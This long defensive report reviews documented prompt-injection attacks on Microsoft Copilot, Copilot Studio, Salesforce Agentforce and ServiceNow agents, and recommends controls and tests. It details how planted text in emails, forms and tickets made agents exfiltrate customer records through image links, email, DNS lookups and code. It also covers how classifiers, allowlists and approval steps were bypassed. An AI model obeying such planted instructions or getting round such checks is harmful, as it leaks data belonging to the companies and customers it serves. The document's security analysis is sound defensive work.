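| Case | How the text got in | Barriers that failed | How the data left | What the victim did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Injection classifier, link removal, content security policy | Image address relayed by Teams | Asked an ordinary question |
| SearchLeak | Link carrying a prompt | Output cleaning, content security policy | Image address relayed by Bing | Clicked once |
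| ReLeak, image | Email | Injection defences, content security policy | Image address relayed by Bing | Asked an ordinary question |
| ReLeak, file | Email | Injection defences; no effective check on links in saved files | Link that Microsoft's servers followed | Asked an ordinary question |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Injection defences, network isolation of the sandbox | Direct connection from the code interpreter | Asked an ordinary question |

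### What changed between EchoLeak and ReLeak

According to Faisal, Cato concludes that each ability Copilot gained, such as displaying images, writing files or running code, became a new way for data to leave, and that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so both conclusions are worth checking against what Microsoft did.

#### Whether each new ability adds an exit

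Generated files are the best evidence for the first conclusion. In EchoLeak, the data could leave only if a browser displayed the answer. Once Copilot could save files, Microsoft's own servers could send the data out after the conversation had ended. In Copirate 365, the email also left through a newly added feature, Copilot's web-page display. In Copilot Cowork, a newer Microsoft agent, a malicious skill could send mail and files to an attacker's server, according to PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control*.

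Images are an exception to this pattern. Copilot could already display them in early 2025, and EchoLeak relied on that ability. The Bing route in ReLeak was an old way to send data out that was still available.

Microsoft widened what the code interpreter could read during this period. It had worked only on files that a user attached or that someone had uploaded to an agent. A change announced in November 2025 let it analyse files that Copilot finds through enterprise search, and Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Files found via Chat search can be now analyzed by code interpreter* (2025) listed the change as launched by April 2026. In its release notes, Microsoft presents the change as a convenience for users. ReLeak probably didn't depend on the change, because the model can write data it has already read into the code. But the change gave the interpreter direct access to more company files some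 months before Cato showed that code in the interpreter could reach the outside world.

Each new ability creates another place where something has to block requests to outside addresses, and the barriers around the chat window may not cover it. This is a weaker version of Cato's claim, but it is more useful to a reviewer because a new ability doesn't necessarily let data out. For example, a draft in Outlook carries nothing out unless the user sends it.

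#### Whether Microsoft's defences have improved

After EchoLeak, according to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began stripping embedded images and the previously overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. It also reportedly gave customers options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. None of the later attacks described here used the Teams service.

In a July 2025 account of its defences, Microsoft distinguished measures that make an attack less likely to succeed from deterministic measures, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. It had used deterministic measures against a data leak through images, which Rehberger had reported, and against certain untrusted links. Microsoft said it also looks for variants of each reported flaw.

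Microsoft's record with Bing falls short of that aim. Bing was on the approved list in 2025, and Varonis sent data out through it in 2026. Cato then did the same, in a report that reached Microsoft on 29 July at the earliest, at least six weeks after Varonis had published. Microsoft may have fixed one Bing feature and missed another, or relied on fixing the other weaknesses in SearchLeak. Either way, its search for variants left a relay open through a site that two published attacks had pointed to.

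Stripping links from incoming mail also has limited effect, because the model can assemble a URL from a description, and in SearchLeak the attacker's text didn't come from an email. A check on outgoing requests applies regardless of what the model has read.

Cato's verdict is harder to support as a statement about Copilot's overall security. Its researchers used AI agents to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. A team that searches harder will find more flaws even in a product that is improving, and nobody has published the share of such attempts that Copilot blocked in 2025 and in 2026. Microsoft did close the particular routes people reported, but planted emails could still get past the injection defences more than a year after EchoLeak.

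Google chose a stricter rule for images. Checkmarx, a security vendor, quotes Google as saying its software identifies external image addresses in Gemini's answers and does not render them, so an EchoLeak-style image leak does not apply to Gemini. Checkmarx also reports that Microsoft did not commit to fixing a similar image leak in Copilot Chat because it did not consider the leak a vulnerability.

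A rule against outside images is simpler to enforce than a long list of approved sites, and users lose little by it if the assistant mostly summarises text. But the vendor has to apply it everywhere. In 2025, GeminiJack used an image address to take data out of Gemini Enterprise, so Google's statement evidently did not cover every product with Gemini in its name. A reviewer should ask about the exact product the company is buying.

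### What an administrator can check

Only Microsoft can close the routes used in these five attacks. It decides which sites Copilot's page may load images from, when the software cleans an answer, whether Bing and Teams fetch external URLs, what its servers do with saved files, and whether the code interpreter can reach the network. A customer can read Copilot's content security policy, because the browser receives it, but cannot change it.

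That limits some published advice. Taler tells security teams to review their lists of approved sites. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) repeats the suggestion and adds that customers should check that Copilot is fully patched. A company can change these lists only for pages it runs itself, and Microsoft patches Copilot's cloud service.

#### Questions for the vendor

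An administrator can still ask the vendor about each exit before approving the product:

- Does the assistant display images from outside sites, and can the customer turn this off?
- Will any approved site fetch an address that someone includes in a request?
- Does the software clean each part of an answer before the browser displays it?
- Do the vendor's servers follow links in files that the assistant has saved?
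- Can code written by the model reach the network, and how recently did someone test this?

The answers should describe tests as well as intentions. Microsoft had given a reassuring answer to the last question in its documentation, and Cato proved that answer wrong.

An administrator can run a harmless test without the vendor's help by putting an image on a server the company controls, asking the assistant in a test account to display it, and checking the server's log for the request. If the request arrives, an attacker could use the same direct route. Other routes may still be open even if no request arrives. Copilot, for example, would probably have passed this test before EchoLeak, because its content security policy blocked direct requests to unknown servers.

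#### Pages the company runs itself

A company that has built its own chat page for an agent does control these barriers. The page's policy should approve as few sites as possible, and the developers should check whether each one fetches addresses on request. Entries that cover many sites, such as every site under a large provider's domain, need particular care because outsiders may be able to create a site that the entry covers. The policy should also restrict fonts and other content, since an image rule alone would not stop a font request like the one in Copirate 365.

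If the page shows answers as the model writes them, the cleaning has to run on each piece before the browser adds it to the page. Allowing only a short list of harmless formatting, such as headings and bold text, is safer than searching for dangerous links because it blocks new ways of writing a link by default.

#### Limiting what can leak

When only the vendor can close a route out, the administrator can still reduce what an attacker could send through it. Keeping outside email out of Copilot's context, where the settings allow it, removes the route in that EchoLeak and all of ReLeak used. This restriction suits teams that handle sensitive data and rarely need summaries of outside email. It would not have stopped SearchLeak, which came in through a link.

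Sensitivity labels are a narrower control. A label can mark a file or email as confidential, for example, and a data loss prevention policy can then stop Copilot from summarising it. If this works, the confidential text never reaches the model, so an attacker can't extract it through Copilot. The control depends on people labelling the right material and on Microsoft enforcing the policy.

TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that a fault Microsoft identified on 21 January 2026 let Copilot Chat process emails marked confidential in the Sent and Drafts folders, despite policies meant to prevent it. The fault didn't affect inboxes, but sent messages often quote the ones they answer. Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* includes a statement in which Microsoft confirmed the problem and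 said it had addressed it. The fault didn't send anything out of a company by itself, but it meant Copilot could use protected mail when following a planted instruction.

An administrator can check the control by saving a labelled draft that contains an invented phrase and then asking Copilot about that phrase. The administrator should test each folder and file store that the policy is supposed to protect, and repeat the test after Microsoft makes changes to the product, such as the code interpreter's new access to search results.

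Underhill also recommends reviewing who can open which SharePoint sites and files. This can greatly reduce the number of documents at risk, but it doesn't protect the user's own mailbox, where SearchLeak got the security code.

#### Finding traces of a leak

Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) suggests that investigators match the outside email with the user's request to Copilot and the outgoing request that followed. How much of this a company can see depends on the route the data takes out. When a browser loads an image through Bing or Teams, the request crosses the company's network, and a web filter that decrypts and records traffic may have logged the full address, including the stolen data. A filter that records only site names will show what looks like an ordinary visit to Bing.

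The heise online article *AI assistant* reports that, for months, Copilot sometimes failed to log its access to a document when a user asked for a summary, and that Microsoft knew about the problem. Copilot may therefore have accessed a file during that period even if the log has no entry for it.

In the two remaining ReLeak attacks, the outgoing request started on Microsoft's systems and never crossed the customer's network. The generated file may still be in OneDrive or SharePoint, with the attacker's address and the stolen data in its link. Investigators should look there for files that Copilot created and nobody remembers requesting. If the code only sends data, the code interpreter leaves no file in the user's storage, so the customer would have to ask Microsoft whether it kept a record of the connection.

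## Deciding which tools a custom agent may use and when

Only Microsoft can close most of the routes by which data can leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot. A company that builds its own agent has more control, because it chooses the tools and can limit what each one accepts. But the company can also add a route that the vendor's defences don't cover. In three of the best-documented attacks on custom agents, the agent leaked the data in an ordinary email that it had permission to send.

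### How a custom agent is assembled

Suppose a company wants an agent to answer service requests that customers send through a web form. In Copilot Studio, the agent's builder, whom Microsoft calls the maker, sets a new form submission as the trigger and writes the instructions. The maker also adds connectors for the customer database and email, and signs in to each one. The agent reuses those sign-ins whenever it runs.

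When a form arrives, the trigger sends the agent a payload, a message with details of the event. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the agent follows both the maker's instructions and any instructions in the payload. Makers can use the payload to explain how to handle a particular event. But it may also contain what the customer typed, so the agent can receive an outsider's words in a message whose instructions it is supposed to follow.

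Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* explains that a trigger can use only the maker's account because nobody may be there to sign in. A Microsoft training page warns makers that the agent acts with their permissions and that its users may be able to reach data through those permissions. *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*, a practitioner's guide, recommends managing such an agent like a service account, an account that belongs to a program. If a sales director builds the agent, it may start with access to every customer record the director can see.

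In Salesforce's Agentforce, administrators choose an agent's actions, such as querying records, and write instructions that Salesforce calls guardrails. Company leaders typically approve these instructions, but their approval doesn't make the software enforce them. An employee often starts a run by asking about a record and sees the answer, but may not see the tool calls the agent made.

### Why an instruction does not enforce access

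A maker might instruct the agent to show customers only their own bookings. The model may not follow this instruction, and the booking database never receives it, only a tool call with a booking number. If the tool accepts any number, nothing outside the model checks that the booking belongs to the customer asking.

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) demonstrates the problem using a travel-booking agent that Tenable built as a test. The agent let customers make, view and change bookings stored in SharePoint. The researchers stored invented names and card numbers there and gave the agent restrictive instructions. It refused to list its tools when asked directly, but listed them after the researchers rephrased the request.

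Tenable had chosen a tool that retrieves one booking at a time, so that a customer could not fetch several. When the researchers asked for three bookings by number, in a plain request with no injection, the agent called the tool three times and returned the card details from each. Nothing limited the number of calls or checked that the bookings belonged to the person asking.

The free trip came from another gap, in the agent's tool for updating bookings. Customers needed to change their dates or the number of guests, but the tool could write to every field, including the price. The researchers got the agent to change the price from $1,000 to $0.

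Tenable, which sells a product for securing AI systems, designed this agent itself, so the test doesn't show how many real agents have the same gaps. But the configuration is plausible, and each tool worked as designed. Tenable reports no fix from Microsoft. It is hard to see what Microsoft could have patched, since only the company that owns the bookings can decide which fields a customer may change.

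The company has to enforce the rule in the tool. When the customer signs in, the website passes the customer's account number to the booking tool without involving the model. The tool adds that number to every query. The model can still supply a booking number, but the database returns nothing if the booking belongs to someone else, whatever the customer has persuaded the model to try.

This works only if the model cannot set the account number. If the model fills it in, a customer can get it to use a different one, and the limit is no stronger than the written instruction. Makers should not assume that a platform checks such values, because Mellafe Zuvic found three agent toolkits that do not by default.

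Thorough testing doesn't guarantee that an agent will always follow an instruction either. Pluto Security, another vendor, found that a Copilot Studio agent can use models from three providers, even within a single turn. An instruction that one model follows closely may have less effect on another.

### Customer records sent out by email

In Tenable's test, the attacker was the customer in the chat. If an agent starts automatically when email arrives, anyone who knows its address has the same opportunity.

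Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on Zenity's own simplified copy of a customer-service agent. McKinsey & Co had built the original in Copilot Studio, and Microsoft had presented it on its YouTube channel as a flagship example. The agent read incoming email, looked up missing customer details and forwarded each request to the right representative. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, connected its copy to a Salesforce customer database.

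Any email sent to the agent's address started a run, with no employee involved at any point. In earlier tests, Zenity had got the agent to reveal the names of its files and tools. The researchers then emailed it instructions to send them the contents of one file, and they received the whole file within seconds. Another email made the agent query Salesforce and send back dozens of customer records.

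The agent sent only as many records as fit into one email, which Zenity puts at about 100 rows, and an attacker would have had to repeat the request to take the rest. Zenity calls this the theft of an entire customer database, which is more than the demonstration showed. Nobody attacked McKinsey's own agent, so the test exposed no real customers.

Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it, and issued a fix on 24 April. It rated the problem critical and paid Zenity $8,000, but didn't explain the fix. Zenity concluded from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added an injection classifier. The original emails no longer worked, but Zenity maintains that reworded ones would still work.

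Zenity advises makers to list the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. This suits an agent that handles reports from a few partners, but a customer-service agent like this one has to accept mail from strangers. Limiting its recipients would have worked better. Zenity describes the agent's job as forwarding requests to colleagues, so its makers could have restricted the email tool to company addresses with almost no effect on that job.

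#### ShareLeak

Capsule Security, a start-up that sells software for checking agents' tool calls, found a similar weakness in Copilot Studio on 24 November 2025. Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-21520 and a CVSS score of 7.5. The attack, which Capsule named ShareLeak, began in the comment field of a public SharePoint form.

CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) explains that Copilot Studio combined the attacker's comment with the agent's own instructions. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) adds that nothing sanitized the comment first and that the attacker had disguised it as a system message. The agent followed it, collected customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected SharePoint lists, and emailed them to the attacker through Outlook.

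Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent sent the data anyway. The data loss prevention policy did not trigger because the agent sent the email through an Outlook action it had permission to use. Nothing checked whether this recipient should receive these records.

#### Whether the ShareLeak patch held

Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026, and Capsule published its findings on 15 April. Claw Times then reported that the patch had not fully prevented data from leaving. The evidence doesn't support that claim, which would matter to anyone who kept an agent running because they trusted the patch.

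Claw Times did no testing and relied on VentureBeat and CSO Online. VentureBeat's headline mentions the patch before the leak, which can suggest that the leak happened after the patch. According to the article, the leak happened during Capsule's testing, despite the safety flag. CSO Online, which received Capsule's disclosures before publication, reports the leak and says Microsoft patched the problem after Capsule reported it. Neither article describes a test after 15 January.

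STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's ratings, which list an official fix and no known exploitation. The best reading is therefore that data left Copilot Studio before the patch, and that nobody has shown the same attack working since. This does not prove that the patch blocks reworded versions of the attack. None of these accounts explains what Microsoft changed, and Zenity's experience with the earlier fix is a reason for caution.

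The public CVE entry would not have helped an administrator find the agents at risk. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) shows that it appeared on 22 January with a single sentence about exposure of sensitive information. It didn't mention SharePoint forms, and customers learned that these were involved almost three months later. VentureBeat suggests examining activity between Capsule's discovery and the patch. It would be safer to start from the day the company connected the agent to a form, because the flaw may have existed long before Capsule found it.

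### Salesforce's public lead form

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns submissions from a public web form into sales leads in a company's customer database, so an outsider can write to that database without an account. Researchers have published three attacks on Agentforce that begin with this form. Salesforce blocked the method the first attack used to get data out, but the next two used other methods.

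#### ForcedLeak

Noma Security reported ForcedLeak, an Agentforce vulnerability with a CVSS score of 9.4, on 28 July 2025. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) describes how the researchers put instructions in the Web-to-Lead form's description field, which had room for long text. When an employee later asked the agent a routine question about the lead, the agent answered it but also followed the planted instructions, searching the database for other leads' information and putting the results into an image address.

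Salesforce's content security policy should have stopped the image from loading, but a domain on its approved list had expired, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that anyone could buy it for as little as $5. A browser compares a site's name with the list and doesn't check who owns it, so a request to the attacker's newly bought domain passed.

Salesforce took back the domain and, on 8 September 2025, began enforcing its Trusted URLs list, which stops Agentforce from producing or calling links to sites the customer has not approved. Salesforce described the list as an extra layer of defence for when a prompt injection has already succeeded.

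TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators have to add every outside domain their agents need. They therefore also have to check that those domains stay registered, which Salesforce had neglected to do. If a marketing team approves a campaign site and lets its registration lapse two years later, it creates the same weakness in its own system. Each entry needs an owner and a review date.

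#### PipeLeak

Capsule published PipeLeak on the same day as ShareLeak. The PipeLeak attack also started with an instruction planted in a lead form and an employee who asked the agent to review the lead. This time the agent retrieved lead records in bulk and sent them out with its email tool. The Trusted URLs list had no effect, because an email can carry data without a link.

Capsule found no limit on how many records the agent would send, and the employee saw no sign that any had been sent. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that the agent "would just continue to leak all the CRM", meaning the customer database. Noma had criticised the agent's broad access to records seven months earlier, and enforcing a list of addresses did not reduce that access.

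Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the exfiltration "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional setting that requires a person to confirm an action. Capsule objected that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Salesforce was right that customers could have prevented the leak, but they would have had to know that the default was unsafe. Salesforce then changed the default. Claw Times quotes a spokesperson as saying the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents now ask for confirmation before email actions unless the customer changes the setting. Salesforce had issued neither a CVE number nor an advisory for PipeLeak when Capsule published.

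#### SalesBleed

In September 2026 Zenity published SalesBleed, another attack through the lead form. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the agent read company names and deal sizes and sent them out through the domain name system, which computers use to find a server by its name. If an attacker owns the domain, a lookup passes the name to a server the attacker controls, so the attacker can receive data written into the name even if no page or image loads.

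The method got past the Trusted URLs control. Zenity reported the bypass in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August. The confirmation Salesforce added for email in April could not have helped, because the agent sent no email.

三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, reports that the text planted in a SalesBleed attack could also make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack, where employees might trust them because they came from the company's own agent. A rule that keeps data inside the company would not prevent this.

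All three attacks on Agentforce required the agent to read records unrelated to the lead in question. According to Zenity, the attacker in SalesBleed could have used the planted text to request anything the agent's query tool could reach. Limiting what the agent could query would have left little to steal in any of these attacks.

### A worked example

In the earlier example, a company's agent answers service requests from a web form. With general-purpose connectors, the agent could query any customer record and email anyone. The company can replace those connectors with narrow tools that accept only the inputs the job requires. The table lists what each tool may handle.

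| Tool | Permitted fields | Permitted rows | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the form | Order number, a topic from a fixed list, and the customer's message | The submission that started the run | None |
| Look up the order | Product, order status and delivery date | The order whose number is on the form | None; the result goes only to the agent |
| Send an email | A prepared text with spaces for the product, status and date | The same order | The address already stored with that order |

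Ordinary software copies the order number from the form to the lookup tool, and the email tool finds the recipient in the database, so the model sets neither value. The model reads the message, picks the prepared text that fits best, and passes anything unusual to an employee. This is much less than a typical agent does, and some companies will conclude they hardly need a language model for it.

The prepared text helps protect customers even when the recipient is fixed, because an attacker could enter another customer's order number and write a message that steers the model. If the model composed the email, the company might send that customer a phishing message. With prepared text, the customer gets an unexpected but harmless update about an order.

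The next table applies these limits to the documented attacks and adds a rule wherever an agent has abilities that the example lacks. The results are based on the researchers' descriptions of the attacks, which they did not rerun against these limits.

| Attack | Limit that stops it | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Zenity's customer-service agent | Email goes only to the address stored with the order, or only to colleagues | Reply to people who are not yet customers |
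| Tenable, card details | The lookup returns no payment fields, and only bookings that belong to the signed-in customer | Tell customers which card they used, or help with a booking that someone else made |
| Tenable, $0 trip | No tool can write to the price field | Give a discount or correct a wrong price |
| ShareLeak | Email goes only to the stored address | Reply to a new address that a customer types into the form |
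| ForcedLeak | The agent can read only the lead in question, and its answers show no outside images | Compare leads, or show pictures from other sites |
| PipeLeak | The agent can read only the lead in question, and email goes only to a fixed address | Send a manager a list of the week's leads |
| SalesBleed, data theft | The agent can read only the lead in question | Answer questions about several customers at once |

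#### Why the row limit does the most

In all three Agentforce attacks, the attacker had submitted the lead in question. An agent that could read only that lead would have had little to reveal except the attacker's own words and any notes that staff had added. This limit works without knowing how the data will leave, so a company that adopted it after ForcedLeak would have been protected against bulk theft through both later attacks, one of which used email and the other name lookups.

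The limit has to cover the whole run, because Tenable's agent got around a limit on single calls by making several. An attacker can also submit the form many times with different order numbers. In the example, this reveals nothing as long as data can leave only by email to the stored address. If a flaw let data out another way, each submission could leak one order, so the company should also cap submissions and require a second detail, such as a postcode. Having customers sign in is stronger, since the software can then confirm that the order is theirs.

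Sales teams often want an agent to rank the week's leads or find similar customers, which an agent confined to one record can't do. The company could build a separate agent for these tasks that reads many records, but only the fields an outsider cannot write freely, such as dates, amounts and choices from a fixed list. It could not read names, because anyone can type a sentence into a company name field. This agent could rank leads by deal size but could not summarise what customers had written.

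#### Where to set the limits

Administrators can set some limits in the database. Salesforce lists permissions and sharing among the controls that customers configure, and an administrator can use these to restrict which records and fields the agent's account can access. Tenable recommends splitting a data store if that is the only way to keep sensitive fields from the agent. In its travel example, the card numbers could have been kept in a separate store that the agent wasn't connected to.

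Other limits depend on the request, such as the rule that an email goes only to the customer whose order the agent has just looked up. Account permissions can't express that rule because the right recipient changes with every run. The company has to build it into the tool, for example as a short workflow that takes an order number, looks up the customer and sends the email itself.

Controls over whole connectors are coarser. Microsoft offers policies that restrict which connectors makers can use, and network isolation for some connectors. Blocking Outlook would have stopped ShareLeak, but it would also have stopped every agent that sends legitimate email. These policies are useful for removing tools that no agent in the company needs.

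### When a tool may run

An administrator can also restrict when an agent acts. Microsoft lets administrators block event triggers with a data policy, and gives preventing exfiltration as one reason to do so. Blocking these triggers would have stopped Zenity's attack, since the agent would no longer have responded to incoming mail by itself. It would not have helped against an attack like ForcedLeak or PipeLeak, in which an employee started the run.

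Another setting blocks makers' credentials, so an agent can act only through the account of a signed-in user. Microsoft scheduled it for 25 August 2026 and left it off by default, according to a notice reproduced by itelio. Microsoft warns that agents started by a schedule or an event fail when the setting is on. The company in the worked example would have to give up its form agent to turn it on.

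A less drastic option is to let the agent prepare an action and wait for a person to approve it. Agentforce now does this for email by default. Microsoft was still developing a similar feature for Copilot Studio when it published *RM570434* (2026) on 1 September. An agent's maker will be able to mark individual tools, such as those that send email or process payments, and the agent will pause before each call to a marked tool, regardless of its instructions.

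Confirmation would have given the employee in PipeLeak a chance to notice that an email full of customer records was going to an unfamiliar address, though people may not reliably catch such things. It works best for rare actions with serious consequences. In the example, the agent can send a prepared status update automatically, but a refund or a change of delivery address should wait for confirmation. If a form requesting either one arrives overnight, the request will wait until morning.

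Copilot Studio can also let outside security software approve or block each tool call, according to VentureBeat. Capsule sells such software, which uses small language models to judge whether a call fits the agent's purpose. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, objects that judging intent will sometimes fail. CrowdStrike sells a competing approach, but his objection applies to any check that depends on a model's interpretation. The rule that email goes only to the stored address requires no interpretation, so a company should write its limits as fixed rules like this one wherever it can and use a model's judgement for the rest.

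#### Checking that the limit is real

A reviewer can test a tool's limits by calling it directly, without the model. For example, in a test system, the reviewer can send the booking tool a signed-in customer's account number with another customer's booking number. If the tool returns the booking, only the model was preventing that access. The reviewer should also test a forbidden field, an outside recipient and a long series of permitted calls.

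Asking an agent to break a rule is a poor way to test whether the rule is enforced. Tenable's agent declined to reveal its tools at first, and a reviewer who stopped there would have approved it.

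## Checking whose permissions an agent acts with

Even a tightly limited tool has to sign in to the database or mailbox under an account. That account's permissions determine what an attacker can do by steering the agent. In the supplier example, Copilot used the purchasing manager's own account, but a custom agent may use someone else's.

### Four possible identities

An agent can act with the permissions of the person asking, the person who built it, a service account that several programs share, or an identity of its own. The table lists the usual consequences of each, though products differ in what they log.

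| Identity | What an attacker who steers the agent gains | What the audit trail usually shows |
|---|---|---|
| The person asking | Whatever that person may open or change | The person's name, often with no sign that an agent acted |
| The maker | Whatever the maker may open or change, whoever asks | The maker's name, even for requests the maker never saw |
| A shared service account | Everything that any program using the account needs | The account's name, but not which program or person was behind the action |
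| The agent's own | Whatever administrators have granted the agent, which may exceed the requester's rights | The agent's name, and the requester's only if the platform records it separately |

When an agent acts as the person asking, its permissions depend on who that person is. Text that an attacker plants in a support ticket can therefore gain the attacker far more if an administrator asks about the ticket than if a trainee does. Now Assist agents act this way by default, and ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* calls this the "dynamic user". ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* warns that the agent inherits all of the user's roles unless an administrator turns on role masking. With masking on, the agent gets only those of the user's roles that are also on the agent's own list. It can then read tickets to write a summary for an administrator without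 also being able to create accounts.

If an agent uses its maker's credentials, a colleague with few rights can misuse it without planting any text, by asking for a record that only the maker may open. Microsoft's documentation is not quite consistent about the default. Microsoft states that connectors and flows in Copilot Studio use the end user's credentials unless the maker changes this, in which case a security scan shows a warning. But Microsoft (2026) also says that certain tools use maker credentials by default, so a reviewer should check each tool separately.

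A maker may also leave the company while the agent keeps running. For its Defender security product, Microsoft publishes search queries that find agents using their maker's credentials and agents whose owners' accounts are disabled.

Shared accounts are harder to defend. An account that serves five agents needs the permissions of all five, so an attacker who steers the least important one gets access meant for the others. The company also can't disable the account without stopping every agent that uses it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises against giving agents shared or long-lived credentials and recommends giving them identities separate from those of staff.

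ServiceNow offers such an identity, called the "AI user", which is an account with fixed roles. It makes an agent's actions easier to identify, but it can also let the agent complete a task that the person asking has no right to perform (the confused deputy in its narrower sense). Role masking does not apply to an agent running as an AI user.

The safest arrangement gives the agent its own identity but allows an action only if both the agent and the person asking are permitted to perform it. In OpenAI's version, each task gets a token tied to the agent and to the person who started the task. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials that cover one resource and one action. An attacker who steers the agent can still misuse those credentials, but only within the task and until they expire.

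Standards for agent permissions are unfinished. By February 2026, the US standards institute NIST had produced only a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). A buyer therefore has to ask each vendor how its product combines the agent's permissions with the user's.

#### Permission to call an agent

ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* explains that an access control list determines who may call an agent, while the agent's identity and any role masking determine what it can do once it is running. Administrators often wrongly assume that restricting who can use an agent also restricts what it can do.

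The list can also protect less than it appears to when one component calls another, because ServiceNow checks access to each component using the identity of the one before it. Suppose an employee who isn't allowed to call a payroll agent starts a workflow that runs as an AI user. When the workflow calls the agent, ServiceNow checks the AI user's permissions, so the employee may reach the agent anyway. An auditor has to follow the whole chain and note each point where the identity changes.

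Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, says makers have had to set both the access list and the identity since the Yokohama Patch 6 and Zurich Patch 1 releases. Chen recommends reviewing agents built before then.

#### What the logs record

OpenAI wants audit evidence to connect the person who started the work with the agent, the task, the action and its effect, but current products don't always make this easy. Microsoft acknowledges that its Graph activity logs do not separate agents from other identities. An agent using its own identity appears as an application, and an agent with a user account appears as a user. Investigators have to combine these records with the sign-in logs to tell which entries came from agents.

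ServiceNow customers have reported similar trouble. In a forum post, *Now Assist AI Agent updates to Incident shows AI did it instead* (2026), an administrator found that a ticket's history listed "AI" as the author of a comment that a user had asked the agent to add. In *How to find AI agent updated history*, another customer, divyanshupa, saw an identifier that changed with every run and matched no record the customer could find. Two forum posts can't show how common this is, but they suggest that the name in a record's history doesn't reliably show whose permissions the agent used.

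### BodySnatcher

BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420) let an outsider impersonate an administrator and instruct a company's ServiceNow agents. Aaron Costello of the security vendor AppOmni reported it on 23 October 2025.

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, can take messages from outside programs such as Slack and Teams. The platform must check that the program is approved and identify the employee who wrote the message. Both checks were weak in the new connections ServiceNow had added to let outside AI agents talk to its own. The connections identified the program by a secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. They identified the employee by matching an email address to an account. Anyone who had the secret and knew an administrator's address could therefore send messages that the platform treated as the administrator's.

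Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, did not help because the attacker never used the login page. The attacker sent messages through the interface for outside programs, where linking an account did not require a second proof. ServiceNow lets customers require one, but AppOmni warns that changing the setting is not enough, because the script that links the accounts must also carry out the check.

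#### How much of the harm came from the agent

AppOmni calls the risk from the identity flaws alone "relatively minimal". An impostor could message a human support worker and try to trick them, but the replies went to an address the impostor did not control. That estimate may be too low for a company whose chatbot could take sensitive actions, such as resetting passwords.

The agents made the impersonation far more dangerous because the attacker's messages could start any active agent that the impersonated user was allowed to run, including agents that nobody had deployed to a chat channel. ServiceNow had supplied its Now Assist customers with an agent that could create records in any table, including those that store user accounts and roles. In AppOmni's demonstration, this agent created an account and gave it the administrator role. Costello then reset the account's password in the usual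 way and logged in.

The agent stopped for approval before each of these changes because its tool ran in what ServiceNow calls supervised mode. But it asked for approval in the same conversation, where the attacker was posing as the administrator and could approve the request. Approval protects against an impostor only if it comes through a channel the impostor can't use, such as the real user's signed-in session.

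The attacker got in through ordinary broken authentication, without prompt injection, and did most of the damage through the agent. Fixing either the authentication or the agent would have stopped this attack, but a company needs to fix both. Secure account linking keeps outsiders out, and removing an overpowered agent also limits what a dishonest employee or a planted ticket can do.

ServiceNow replaced the secrets and removed the agent on 30 October 2025. Its CVE Program entry, *CVE-2025-12420*, published on 12 January 2026, scores the flaw 9.3. The description covers only the impersonation, not agents, although Now Assist AI Agents is one of the two affected products. A security team that read only the description could have missed why the flaw mattered so much. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reported no sign of exploitation.

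Companies that host ServiceNow themselves had to install the update. AppOmni says cloud customers don't need to do anything, but ServiceNow also sent updates to "hosted customers with unique configurations", who should check their versions. The earliest fixed versions are 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 for Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 for the Virtual Agent API.

Customers can build agents as powerful as the one that was removed. AppOmni recommends reviewing each agent before it goes live and switching off those nobody uses. In BodySnatcher, an attacker could run any active agent. AI Control Tower, ServiceNow's console for managing agents, flags any idle for more than 90 days.

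### When a weak agent recruits a stronger one

In November 2025 AppOmni described another way to reach a powerful ServiceNow agent, this time without impersonating anyone. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find each other and hand over work they cannot do alone. Costello showed that text in a ticket could make a harmless agent use this feature on an attacker's behalf, which AppOmni calls second-order prompt injection.

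The test used two agents that ServiceNow supplied. One read support tickets and sorted them into categories. The other could read, create and update tickets and similar records. Only an administrator could use either agent. Costello created a user who could submit tickets but not read anyone else's. That user submitted a ticket with instructions in its description.

When the administrator asked for the ticket to be categorised, the sorting agent read the planted instructions but could not carry them out itself, so the platform found an agent that could. That second agent copied text from a confidential ticket into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, planted text led agents to give an attacker's account administrator rights and to email the contents of records outside the company.

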